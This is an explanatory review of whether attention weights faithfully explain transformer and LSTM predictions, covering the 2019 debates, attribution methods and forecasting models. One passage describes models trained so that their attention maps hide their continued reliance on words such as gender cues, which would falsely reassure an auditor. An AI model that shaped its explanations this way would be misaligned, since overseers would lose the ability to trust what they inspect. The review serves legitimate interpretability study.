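# Do attention weights explain what a transformer does? The evidence, and the case of masked forecasting models

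## What are attention weights, and what would make them an explanation?

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence, such as the words of a sentence or the hourly readings of an electricity meter, and computes a prediction from it. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. The large language models behind chatbots are now transformers, and researchers also use transformers to forecast power demand, road traffic and the weather.

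Each position in the sequence draws on other positions through a weighted average, whose weights are called attention weights. They lie between 0 and 1, the weights for any one position sum to 1, and software can show them as a coloured grid. Such a grid looks much like an explanation that the model produced its output because it gave most of its weight to a particular word. Vaswani and colleagues wrote that attention "could yield more interpretable models" and pointed to weights that seemed to follow the syntax of a sentence.

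Some designers restrict attention weights in advance rather than only inspecting them afterwards. In *CaTs and DAGs*, Vowels, Rochat and Akbari (2024) built a transformer in which one variable can draw on another only where a causal diagram has an arrow, and they count interpretability among the benefits. Designers of forecasting models have adopted the same idea. Whether weights explain anything, restricted or not, depends on what the weights are and on what "explain" means, which people tend to leave vague.

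### How a transformer computes the weights

The model first splits its input into tokens, the units it works on. In text, a token is a word or a piece of one. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026), an interactive teaching tool, splits the phrase "Data visualization empowers" into four tokens, because "empowers" becomes "em" and "powers". The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the original transformer), and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the sequence, because attention by itself ignores order. From then on, the model holds one vector per position and repeatedly updates it.

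An attention head is the unit that does the averaging. It multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices and so produces a query, a key and a value vector. To update a position, the head takes that position's query and computes its dot product with the key of every position it may draw on. Each dot product, divided by the square root of the key's length $d$, is a score. A function called softmax then raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, which turns the scores into shares. The head's output is the average of the value vectors, weighted by those shares. With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked as the rows of matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the whole operation is

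$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$. Without the division by $\sqrt{d}$, vectors with many entries would therefore give large scores, softmax would put nearly all the weight on a single position, and training could hardly adjust the weights.

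If the third token of a sentence has scaled scores of 2 for the first token, 1 for the second and 0 for itself, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the value vectors were single numbers, say 10, 20 and 30, the head would output about 14.2 at the third position.

Adding 5 to all three scores would not change the weights, so a weight of 0.67 shows only that the first token scored higher than the other two. The weights must also sum to 1, even when no position holds anything useful. In this report, "attends to" means only "gives weight to", because the word "attention" implies noticing, which nothing in the formula supports.

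Each head produces one grid. The half of the original transformer that processes the input sentence has six layers with eight heads each, so that half alone produces 48 grids for a single sentence. Each layer also has two parts that produce no grid.

The residual connection adds the heads' output to the vector already at the position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have added. In the worked example, the third token gives itself a weight of 0.09, but its old vector also comes through the residual connection, up to some rescaling. The attention weights don't include that contribution, so 0.09 doesn't mean that the token supplies 9% of its own new vector.

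The feed-forward part comes after attention, where positions exchange content. It is a small network, $\max(0,\,xW_1+b_1)W_2+b_2$, that the model applies to the result at each position separately. In the original design, it expands the 512 numbers at each position to 2,048 and then reduces them back to 512.

### Two masks, and two meanings of "causal"

A model that learns to predict the next item must not have access to that item during training. Designers prevent this with a causal mask, which sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax. Since $e^{-\infty}=0$, those positions get no weight. Suppose the sentence above has a fourth token, and the third token's score for it is 3. Without a mask, the fourth token would get a weight of 0.64, and the other three would get 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. With the mask, the fourth token gets 0, and the other weights are again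 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

"Causal" here refers only to order in time. A causal mask lets a forecast use any past input, whether or not that input causes what is being forecast. For example, a storm forecast can use a falling barometer reading, which precedes the storm but doesn't cause it.

A structural mask, by contrast, has a row and a column for each variable, and each entry determines whether the row's variable may attend to the column's. The entries come from a graph whose arrows represent influence. Vowels and colleagues use a directed acyclic graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects without forming loops, and assume that someone has supplied the correct one. They call the ordinary causal mask, which hides later positions, a weak constraint and liken it to Granger causality, which holds when the past of one series improves the prediction of another beyond what the other recorded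 series provide. This comparison overstates what the causal mask does, because the mask only hides later positions and does not test whether one series helps predict another.

Even Granger causality is much weaker than causation in the everyday sense. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (Chen and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a central bank's policy rate. If the rate Granger-causes inflation, past rates improve forecasts of inflation, given the other series in the model. But inflation might not respond in the same way if the bank deliberately changed the rate.

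Structural masks differ in how they enter the formula. *Transforming Causality* (2025) uses a table of zeros and ones to give excluded sources zero attention in every layer, though a source can still have an indirect influence through several steps across layers unless the design prevents that too. *Mask2Cause* (2026) learns its graph during training. Each pair of variables has a gate $g$ between 0 and 1, and the model adds $\log g$ to the score, which multiplies the exponential by $g$. For example, a gate of 0.01 reduces the term to a hundredth of its value. A gate of exactly 0 would block the link, but *Mask2Cause* keeps its gates slightly above zero, so it only approximates a block.

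Vowels and colleagues' published formula multiplies the scores by 0 or 1 before the softmax. Taken literally, this does not block any token, because a token with a score of 0 still receives weight. The third token in the worked example has a score of 0 and a weight of 0.09. Zero and minus infinity are easy to confuse here, so a reader who wants to know what a mask blocks has to check which one the code uses for masked scores.

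### What counts as a token in a time series

Text comes in words. A table of measurements has no obvious units, and designers of forecasting models have tried several.

Early models made one token per time step from all the variables recorded at that step. PatchTST, a widely used forecaster, cuts each series into patches (short runs of consecutive observations) and processes each variable separately with the same network. iTransformer turns a variable's entire recorded history into one token, so attention runs between variables instead of time steps.

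The choice of token determines what an attention weight relates. Chen and Wang's running example is a small panel of inflation, output growth and a short-term interest rate. With ten years of quarterly data and one token per time step, each head produces a 40-by-40 grid of weights between quarters, and no cell is specific to the interest rate. With one token per variable, the grid is 3 by 3. One cell shows how much the inflation token attends to the interest-rate token, but no cell refers to a date. PatchTST relates stretches of a single series to each other, so it has no cell for a link between two series. The statement "the model attends to the interest rate" can therefore be true of only some of these models.

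Structural masks depend on the same choice. If a token holds all three variables for a quarter, a mask on that token blocks all three or none. *Mask2Cause* therefore gives each variable its own token. In *Transforming Causality*, a variable can occupy several tokens, so the method copies that variable's row and column of the mask to cover them.

Economists have an older model to compare this with. A vector autoregression forecasts several series at once from fixed multiples of their recent values. Chen and Wang show that a forecast from a single attention layer with time-step tokens has the same outward form, a weighted sum over the last $L$ observations:

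$$\hat{y}_t=\sum_{i=1}^{L} a_i(y_{t-L},\dots,y_{t-1})\;v(y_{t-i})$$

Here $v$ produces the value vector for an observation and $a_i$ is the attention weight on the observation $i$ steps back. The coefficients of a vector autoregression are fixed once estimated, and a statistician can test whether one of them is zero. The weights $a_i$, however, depend on the whole window, and the model recomputes them at every date. The same fitted model may put most of its weight on last quarter in a calm year and on a distant inflation episode in a turbulent one. A single grid of weights therefore describes only one forecast. Chen and Wang also warn against reading the weights as impulse responses, the curves economists use to trace how a shock to one variable affects the others over time.

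### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two largely separate qualities of an explanation, plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model arrived at its output. The paper gives the example of a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation, because it creates confidence in a process the model did not use.

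They also construct a case in which a system's explanations help people but are all false. The system colours the words of a text to show which of them mattered to the model. When the model's answer is right, the system colours content words at random. When the answer is wrong, it colours random punctuation marks. People who use the system do better at their task because a sensible-looking map indicates a correct answer. But no map shows what mattered to the model, since the system chose what to colour at random, and a survey of satisfied users would not reveal this.

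Something like this fictional case can happen with attention weights, even though they come from the model's own computation. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) describes models trained with a penalty for attention to a chosen set of words. In most of the models and tasks, the total weight on those words fell steeply while accuracy stayed within 2% of the original. Someone checking the grid to make sure that a model ignores, say, words that reveal a person's gender would be reassured even if the model still used them.

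Several of Jacovi and Goldberg's rules apply directly to forecasting. They argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. An economist who finds that a grid agrees with textbook theory has learned only that the grid is plausible. A structural mask makes this problem worse. If an expert draws the graph and the mask confines the weights to it, the grid will match the expert's view of which links exist, whatever the model does with those links. That agreement comes from the design, so it is not evidence about the model's computation.

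Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that calling a model interpretable by design is a claim that needs testing, and that such models must pass the same tests as explanations added to a finished model. Their example is attention, which some researchers had treated as interpretable in itself until a series of papers in 2019 put that in doubt. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) disputed part of that criticism and argued that whether attention is an explanation depends on how one defines explanation.

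Jacovi and Goldberg also caution the critics that a single counterexample proves little, because any explanation simplifies the model and so will depart from it on some input. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may be high for one task or region of inputs and low for another. That seems right, but it makes the question harder to settle, since one then has to ask how faithful a grid of attention weights is, and for which tasks and inputs.

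### Three claims behind "attention explains"

Someone who shows a grid of attention weights may be claiming that it shows where information moved, which inputs mattered, or how the model computed its output. Evidence for one of these claims may not establish the others.

The weights best support the claim about how information moves between positions. Elhage and colleagues describe an attention head as copying information from one token's residual stream to another's. The weights form a matrix $A$ that mixes positions, while a separate product of matrices, $W_O W_V$, determines what the head reads from the source and writes to the destination. Once the weights are fixed, neither part depends on the other. A grid of weights therefore correctly records the proportions in which positions contributed, for one head in one layer, but not what they contributed. If a head gives the interest rate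 a weight of 0.67, the grid would look the same whether the head passed on the rate's level or its recent trend.

To claim that an input mattered is to claim that changing it would change the output. Jacovi and Goldberg treat coloured maps as claims of this kind and describe the obvious test, which is to erase the supposedly important words and see whether the decision changes. A high weight does not guarantee that it will, because later layers may not use the head's output. The weights can also change without affecting that output. If the first two tokens of the worked example both had the value 10, swapping their weights of 0.67 and 0.24 would leave the head's output exactly the same. Erasing a word with a low weight may still change the decision, because a token's own content also travels along the residual connection.

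The claim about computation is the most demanding. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions visits to "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally". An earlier analysis had traced this output, through attention, to the first "Sally". Kamath and colleagues accept that this is true but don't consider it a useful explanation, because it leaves out why the weight went to "Sally" and not to some other word.

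In their own answer, some heads first copy the information that the preceding word was "Aunt" onto the position of "Sally". Later heads match the second "Aunt" with positions that hold a name, especially the name of an aunt or uncle. To test this, the researchers suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" signal in the keys of the relevant heads, roughly 3 to 10% of all heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and produced generic aunts' names. An account like this explains why the weights are what they are, which the grid alone doesn't show.

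In forecasting models, much of the computation may happen outside attention. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (Kim and Kim, 2026) examines where a model computes properties of a series, such as its volatility. Kim and Kim trained simple linear classifiers to recover these properties from the model's internal vectors before and after each part of the first layer, and took a jump in accuracy as a sign that the part in between had computed the property. In PatchTST, averaged over eight datasets, attention raised accuracy by 6.4 percentage points and the feed-forward part by 20.4. In iTransformer, where each token is a whole variable, attention's gain was 2.5 times the feed-forward part's. Kim and Kim point out that such classifiers detect information that can be read from the vectors, which the model may not use in its forecast.

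They therefore also switched off attention in a trained PatchTST. Its forecasting error rose by 14.4%, so the model did rely on attention for something. But when they trained PatchTST from the start without attention, its error was only 2.0% higher than the full model's. That version has no attention weights, so whatever explains its forecasts must lie in the feed-forward part and the final linear step that turns the vectors into a prediction.

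## What did the first tests on attention find, and how were they answered?

In 2019, researchers in language processing began to test whether attention weights explain the predictions of text classifiers. Most of their models were recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. A recurrent network processes a text word by word and updates a vector called the hidden state after each word. The researchers usually used a bidirectional LSTM, which processes the text forwards and backwards, so the hidden state at each word can hold information about any other word.

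A single attention layer follows. It gives the hidden state $h_t$ at each word a weight $\alpha_t$ and averages the hidden states, and a final step turns the average into a prediction:

$$\hat{y}=\sigma\left(\theta\cdot\sum_t \alpha_t h_t\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is a learned vector and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability. Such a classifier has only one row of weights per text, and everything that affects the prediction passes through the weighted average. A reader might therefore colour each word by its weight and take the darkest words as the reason for the prediction.

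### Comparing the weights with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights faithfully explained a prediction, they would agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and very different weights would produce a different prediction. They tested both expectations on eight classification and two question-answering datasets. The tasks included judging whether a film review is positive, sorting newsgroup posts into hockey and baseball, and telling from a hospital discharge summary whether a patient has diabetes.

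For comparison, they used gradients and leave-one-out scores. A gradient measures how much the prediction would change if a word's input changed very slightly, here with the attention weights held fixed. A leave-one-out score is the change in the prediction after deleting the word. To compare two rankings of the words, they used Kendall's $\tau$, the share of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings have a $\tau$ of 1, and unrelated rankings have a $\tau$ of about 0. A $\tau$ of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs.

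With the LSTM, the average $\tau$ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.35 to 0.47 on every classification dataset except the newsgroup posts, where it was 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. On question answering, it ranged from 0.17 to 0.30. Leave-one-out scores gave similar results.

Jain and Wallace also trained a simpler model that processes each word separately before the attention layer, so no word's vector contains information about its neighbours. In this model $\tau$ rose to between 0.53 and 0.81 on the classification datasets, and to about 0.65 on the newsgroup posts. They therefore suspected that the LSTM's hidden states caused its lower $\tau$. The LSTM's attention weights apply to hidden states, each of which may reflect the whole text, but a coloured map shows those weights on the original words.

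Jain and Wallace acknowledged that Kendall's $\tau$ counts every pair of words, so the more or less random order of the many words that hardly matter could lower the score. But this noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores, which was still higher than that between attention and leave-one-out scores by more than 0.2 on average. Jain and Wallace could not rule out that attention picks the right top few words and gets only the rest in the wrong order.

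### Different weights, same prediction

One of Jain and Wallace's examples is a negative film review. The LSTM gives it a 0.01 probability of being positive, and the attention weights suggest that the word "waste" is largely responsible. But Jain and Wallace found other attention weights that point to the word "was" and also give 0.01.

They looked for such cases in two ways. First, they shuffled each text's attention weights among its words 100 times, kept the hidden states fixed, and recorded the median change in the prediction. In many texts this change was small even though one word had originally had a large weight. For the film review it was 0.006.

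They also searched for weights as different as possible from the original ones that would leave the prediction almost unchanged. In essence, they solved

$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \text{JSD}(\tilde\alpha,\alpha)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\text{TVD}\big(\hat y(\tilde\alpha),\hat y(\alpha)\big)\le\epsilon$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two sets of weights are. It is 0 if they are identical and about 0.69 if no word has weight in both. When there are two classes, the total variation distance (TVD) is the change in the predicted probability. With $\epsilon$ set to 0.01 for text classification, the search reached a JSD close to 0.69 for many texts.

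This can happen because each word adds its attention weight $\alpha_t$ times a score, $\theta\cdot h_t$, to the classifier's total, so weight can move between words with equal scores without changing the prediction. An LSTM can spread information about the text over all its hidden states, so many positions may have similar scores. *Is Attention Explanation?*, a 2022 review of the debate by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, cites later work by Tutek and Šnajder, which found that all the words in such models have roughly the same influence on the prediction.

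Changing the attention weights did change the prediction for discharge summaries of patients with diabetes, probably because a few words in the summary are strong evidence of the diagnosis. Jain and Wallace treated this as an exception, but it suggests that the weights are more informative when the evidence is in a few places.

### Removing weights until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test. They asked only whether the weights identify the important inputs to the attention layer itself, not whether they identify the important words. Their models sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics, and reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp into five or ten ratings. Some models had one attention layer over all the words. Others attended first to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences, and for these Serrano and Smith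 tested only the second step.

They set a weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 again, and reran the final step. Without the rescaling, the average would shrink towards zero. That never happens in training, so the model's response might not reflect its normal behaviour.

Removing the largest weight nearly always changed the output probabilities more than removing a random one. In the few cases where it didn't, the two weights were usually close in size. This favours attention, but the difference in effect was often close to zero even when the largest weight exceeded the random one by 0.4. In the recurrent models that attend to sentences, neither removal changed the decision in 84.2% to 89.6% of texts, depending on the dataset, although these models typically spread their weight over ten sentences or fewer. Serrano and Smith suggest that this is because the texts are repetitive.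 A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it.

If that is so, removing one item at a time will miss items that the model uses. Serrano and Smith therefore removed items cumulatively, starting from the top of a ranking, until the model's decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Trying every possible set of items would have taken far too long, so they compared the attention ranking with three others: a random order, the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, and the product of gradient and weight.

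Attention usually did better than chance and worse than the gradient. In ten of the 16 models that let items exchange information before the attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking on more than half the texts. In all 16, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did.

This evidence is stronger than a low correlation because it doesn't depend on gradients being an accurate measure of importance. If removing a small set of items that attention ranks low changes the decision, then the decision depended on something the attention ranking doesn't reflect. Serrano and Smith don't claim that the gradient ranking finds the smallest set of items whose removal changes the decision.

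In recurrent models with attention over hundreds of words, the decision often changed only after a very large share of the words had been removed. An explanation made up of hundreds of words is not very useful, even if it is correct.

Serrano and Smith also varied how far information could travel before the attention layer. When each word's vector could draw only on its close neighbours, decisions changed much sooner. When it could draw on no other words, they changed sooner still, and attention did about as well as gradients or better. That agrees with Jain and Wallace's result for their simpler model. Accuracy was between 1.5 and 6.4 percentage points lower than with the recurrent versions, a loss many designers might accept if they cared about the explanation.

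### Wiegreffe and Pinter's four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation experiments convincing but objected to the alternative weights. In a trained model, the attention layer computes the weights, and training has fitted that layer to the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights by hand, separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce the replacements. Wiegreffe and Pinter also rejected the premise that an explanation must be the only one possible, and argued that attention may be one of several. The average film review in the data has 179 tokens, and it isn't surprising that 179 weights can be rearranged to give the same single number.

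They then ran four tests with the same kind of LSTM on six of the two-class datasets. They reported F1 scores, which combine the share of true cases the model finds with the share of its positive answers that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the models needed attention at all by training versions in which every word always had the same weight. F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 on anaemia, but only from 0.942 to 0.934 on the newsgroup posts and from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles. This suggests that some of Jain and Wallace's datasets could not settle whether attention explains a model's predictions, because shuffling the weights will make little difference if a model does as well with equal ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the newsgroup posts and the news articles from their later tests.

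The newsgroup posts also produced Jain and Wallace's lowest correlations, so some of their most striking figures came from a poor test case. But the correlations on the other datasets were still modest. And a hockey-or-baseball classifier with attention will produce a coloured map whether or not it needs its attention weights, so the warning against trusting such maps applies there too.

Next, Wiegreffe and Pinter asked how much two sets of weights must differ before the difference is remarkable, a baseline Jain and Wallace had not given. They trained eight models that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. The weights barely varied on short film reviews but varied a good deal on summaries of patients without diabetes. For those summaries, it is therefore less impressive that a deliberate search could also change the weights.

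But this result can also count against attention as an explanation. If ordinary retraining produces a model that predicts equally well with quite different attention weights, those weights depend partly on chance. In *Is "Attention = Explanation"?*, a joint talk looking back on the dispute, Jain and Wiegreffe (2023) listed high variation between training runs as a possible reason not to use the weights as a faithful explanation.

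For a third test, they gave the LSTM's weights to a simpler model that processes each word without its context. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not help another model, and if alternative weights were equally good explanations, they should help as much as the LSTM's own. The table shows the simpler model's F1 score with each set of weights.

| Weights given to the simple model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
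|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From an LSTM trained to have different weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple model did better with the ordinary LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, although the gain on short film reviews was tiny. The LSTM's weights are therefore not arbitrary, and clearly carry information about which words matter for the task. The test does not establish whether they are faithful, meaning that they show which words the LSTM relied on, because weights can help a second model and still misdescribe the first.

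The last row of the table comes from the fourth test, which repairs the flaw that Wiegreffe and Pinter saw in the original search. They trained a complete second LSTM to imitate the predictions of the first while moving its weights away, by minimising

$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

where $b$ is the ordinary model, $a$ is the new one, and KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) grows as the two sets of weights move apart. A larger $\lambda$ puts more value on different weights and less on matching predictions. Since one set of parameters has to serve for all texts, the new model has far less freedom than a separate search for each text.

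Wiegreffe and Pinter found such a model for each of the four remaining datasets. Each model's weights lay at an average distance of more than 0.4 from the original's, out of a maximum of about 0.69, and its F1 was within 0.01 of the original's. Increasing the distance further lowered F1 more on some datasets than on others. On the diabetes dataset, raising it to 0.646 lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.690. On long film reviews, raising it to 0.691, almost the maximum, lowered F1 only from 0.902 to 0.888.

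Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that Jain and Wallace had considerably exaggerated how easily the weights can be changed, and their figures supported this. But they also confirmed that very different weights can accompany nearly the same predictions in a properly trained model, and wrote that this should give pause to anyone looking for one true, faithful interpretation. They further argued that the new weights were poor guides for the simple model, often worse than equal weights. This shows that the new maps point to less useful words, but it doesn't restore confidence in maps generally, because someone with only a trained model and its map can't tell which kind of map it is.

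Jain answered the objections at the time, and the 2023 talk repeats the replies. Jain accepted that the weights belong with the layer that computes them, but asked why people then present maps for a handful of texts. Jain also accepted that a prediction can have several valid causes, but asked whether attention shows which of them the model used. The second question seems to me harder to answer, and none of the four tests answers it.

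### Why use attention when other methods exist?

Most papers in the debate were concerned with which input words mattered most to a prediction, usually to help someone developing the model. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, thought both camps had overlooked the simpler point that attribution methods, which score each input by its importance to an output, are designed for this purpose. They call these saliency methods and saw no good reason to prefer attention.

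Their main argument concerns how much of the model each method covers. An attention weight describes one step, at which the hidden states may already have mixed information from several words. An attribution method usually takes in the whole path from the input words to the prediction. One simple method multiplies the gradient for each word by the word's own input vector:

$$\nabla_{x_i} f(x)\cdot x_i$$

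The multiplication matters because a gradient alone measures how sensitive the output is to an input, not how much that input contributed. If the output is $5x_1+x_2$, with $x_1=0$ and $x_2=3$, it is most sensitive to $x_1$, but all of its value comes from $x_2$. Other attribution methods delete inputs and measure the effect, average gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, or pass the prediction backwards through the network and divide it among the inputs at each layer.

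Convenience doesn't justify using attention either, since computing a gradient takes one line of code and one extra pass through the model. Bastings and Filippova also found it ironic that researchers judged attention by comparing it with gradients, because anyone who trusts gradients as the standard could use them as the explanation.

They acknowledged attribution's weaknesses. Deleting a word produces a text unlike those in training, and that alone may change the prediction. Some attribution methods give unreliable results, and a list of one score per word explains a complicated model only in a narrow sense. They also did not rule out studying what attention does inside a model, or using it to help people with a task.

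Bibal and colleagues offered two replies. The first is that the model already learns attention to improve its performance, so it would be useful if the weights also served as an explanation. This is a reason to hope that attention explains what the model does, but it isn't evidence that it does. The second is that the debate has prompted researchers to design models whose attention is more faithful. This reply is stronger, but it concerns models built or trained differently, which need their own tests. For the narrow purpose of ranking inputs in an ordinary model, Bastings and Filippova make the more convincing case.

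### Is agreement with another method a fair standard?

Their case, like Jain and Wallace's use of correlations, depends on attribution methods being reasonably good. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) tested whether these methods agree with each other. They compared five methods on a bidirectional LSTM and on DistilBERT, a small transformer. Two tasks involved classifying a single text, and three involved a pair of texts, for example deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

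Across all models and tasks, the average $\tau$ was 0.27 between attribution methods and 0.17 between attention and attribution methods. The models differed greatly. On the LSTM, attribution methods agreed with each other at 0.43 and with attention at 0.18. On DistilBERT, they agreed less with each other (0.11) than with attention (0.17). The attribution methods would also fail the standard that Jain and Wallace applied to attention.

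Neely, Schouten and colleagues argued in a fuller version, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), that researchers should stop using such correlations to judge attention, partly because similar maps can have unrelated rankings. On the sentence "technically, the film is about as interesting as an insurance commercial", the methods highlighted roughly the same words, yet their average $\tau$ was 0.01. They also doubted that a single correct ranking exists. If two words together make one sentence contradict another, it isn't clear which should rank first.

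This is a serious objection to correlation as a general standard, but it weakens the 2019 result less than it might appear to. On long film reviews with the LSTM, the setting closest to Jain and Wallace's, the three attribution methods that don't share an algorithm (LIME, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT) had correlations of 0.59 to 0.73 with each other, but only 0.20 to 0.25 with attention. The three methods could share an error, but attention is the outlier here. For transformers and for pairs of texts, where the attribution methods themselves disagree, a low correlation with one of them is almost no evidence about attention.

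It is less clear what should replace the correlations. The 2021 paper recommends diagnostic tests of each method's quality. The 2022 paper adds that people should check whether explanations fit human intuition for the use at hand. That check would measure plausibility but, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, it cannot measure faithfulness, which was the point in dispute.

### What each side meant by "explanation"

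Some of the disagreement is about what "explanation" means. Jain and Wallace wanted faithful explanations of single predictions, so it mattered a great deal to them whether another set of weights would have worked as well. Wiegreffe and Pinter pointed out that some researchers use "explanation" for a plausible account of a decision, much as people justify their own actions afterwards. In that sense, a second plausible account doesn't count against the first, and the way to judge either is to ask people. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that if explanation means showing how the model as a whole links inputs to outputs, it makes sense to require a unique set of weights, and their fourth test addresses that requirement.

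The review by Bibal and colleagues shows how widely the meaning of "explanation" varied in later work. It describes an experiment by Vashishth and colleagues in which people judged whether the three words with the highest weights in each of 200 texts were relevant to the prediction. The judges agreed closely with one another, which Bibal and colleagues take as a sign that highly weighted words can form a plausible explanation. Mohankumar and colleagues found that LSTMs on several datasets gave significant attention to punctuation, which hardly anyone would find plausible as an explanation. Neither result is evidence about faithfulness. Later researchers trained models whose weights misled people about what the models relied on.

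Other studies in the review treat attention as a "global" explanation, an account of how a model behaves in general. They found attention heads in transformers that follow grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object. This can be true without explaining why the model gave a particular answer to a particular text. So one paper can report that attention is an explanation and another that it isn't, without contradicting each other.

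Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten took a more radical position, which Bibal and colleagues also discuss. They argued that attention weights alone can't be a causal explanation of a model's behaviour, because nobody can isolate the link between the attention layer and the output from the rest of the model. This argument doesn't rule out the experiments with altered weights. In the LSTM classifiers one can change the weights, hold the hidden states fixed and observe the output, as Jain and Wallace did. The remaining problem is that the altered model may not behave like the trained one, as Wiegreffe and Pinter had already objected.

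By 2023 the two sides largely agreed. Jain and Wiegreffe both accepted that the two searches had found alternative weights, that whether attention explains a model's output depends on the dataset and the model, and that attention in an LSTM can be a faithful explanation under certain conditions. They also agreed that faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody has the true explanation to compare with.

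### How far results from one attention layer carry over

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both positions from 2019 rest mainly on experiments. Their results are established only for the models tested, which were mostly recurrent networks with one attention layer, classifying one text at a time. Serrano and Smith warned that models with several heads, or with attention between all positions, might behave differently.

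Models differ in how much they depend on attention. Neely and colleagues repeated the equal-weights test on both of their models. The LSTM's accuracy fell by less than 0.01 on every dataset, including those with pairs of sentences. DistilBERT's fell by 0.011 on long film reviews, but by 0.10 and 0.18 on two tasks that involve judging whether one sentence follows from another. The claim that attention hardly matters to the prediction therefore doesn't extend from these LSTMs to transformers in general. The effect of changing the weights also depends on the task. Vashishth and colleagues, whose work Bibal and colleagues review, found that altering the weights made performance significantly worse on translation and on tasks with two texts. But even when a model depends on its attention, the weights may not faithfully explain its predictions.

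The problem of mixed information also arises in transformers, but there the attention layers themselves do the mixing. In the LSTM classifiers, the recurrent part mixes information from different words before the only attention layer. In a transformer, each attention layer mixes it again for the next, so after the first layer a weight no longer refers to a single word. A transformer also produces far more rows of weights than the single row in the 2019 classifiers. Jain and Wiegreffe calculated that a language model with 40 layers and 40 heads per layer produces 160,000 rows for an input of 100 tokens. To compare a transformer's attention with gradients or remove its largest weight, researchers first have to decide which rows to use or how to combine them.

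Researchers now often make a weaker claim about attention weights. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of language models told not to use a certain word, measured how much attention went to the forbidden word in the instruction. In cases where the models were most inclined to use the word, the average weight was 0.011 when they used it and 0.012 when they avoided it. The study describes attention weights as a signal of routing, not a direct indicator of which information the model uses.

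## What do the weights of a deep transformer leave out?

Researchers now make the more modest claim that attention weights describe routing. Even if that is true, the weights leave out most of the computation. They don't show how much content each position supplied, whether other weights would have worked as well, which words the content originally came from, or why each position received the weight it did. Researchers have proposed methods for filling each of these gaps, and some work much better than others.

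### The size of what a head averages

A head multiplies each value vector by a weight, and value vectors differ in length. A weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.08, while a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 5 contributes one of length 1, more than twelve times as long. Yet on the grid of attention weights, the first position would look four times as important as the second.

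Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, wrote a head's output at position $i$ as

$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j),\qquad f(x)=(xW_V+b_V)\,W_O$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight on position $j$ and $f(x_j)$ is that position's value vector after the head's output matrix, the form in which it reaches the residual stream. They proposed to measure the length of the whole product $\alpha_{ij}f(x_j)$ instead of the weight alone.

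They tried this on BERT, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 heads and no causal mask, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT's input contains separator tokens, which mark where a stretch of text ends. Earlier analyses had found that separators receive very large weights even though they have no meaning of their own. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the larger the weight on a separator, the shorter its vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69), so separators contributed little. This supports a guess Clark and colleagues made in 2019, that BERT's heads attend to the separator as a way of doing nothing when no other token is useful.

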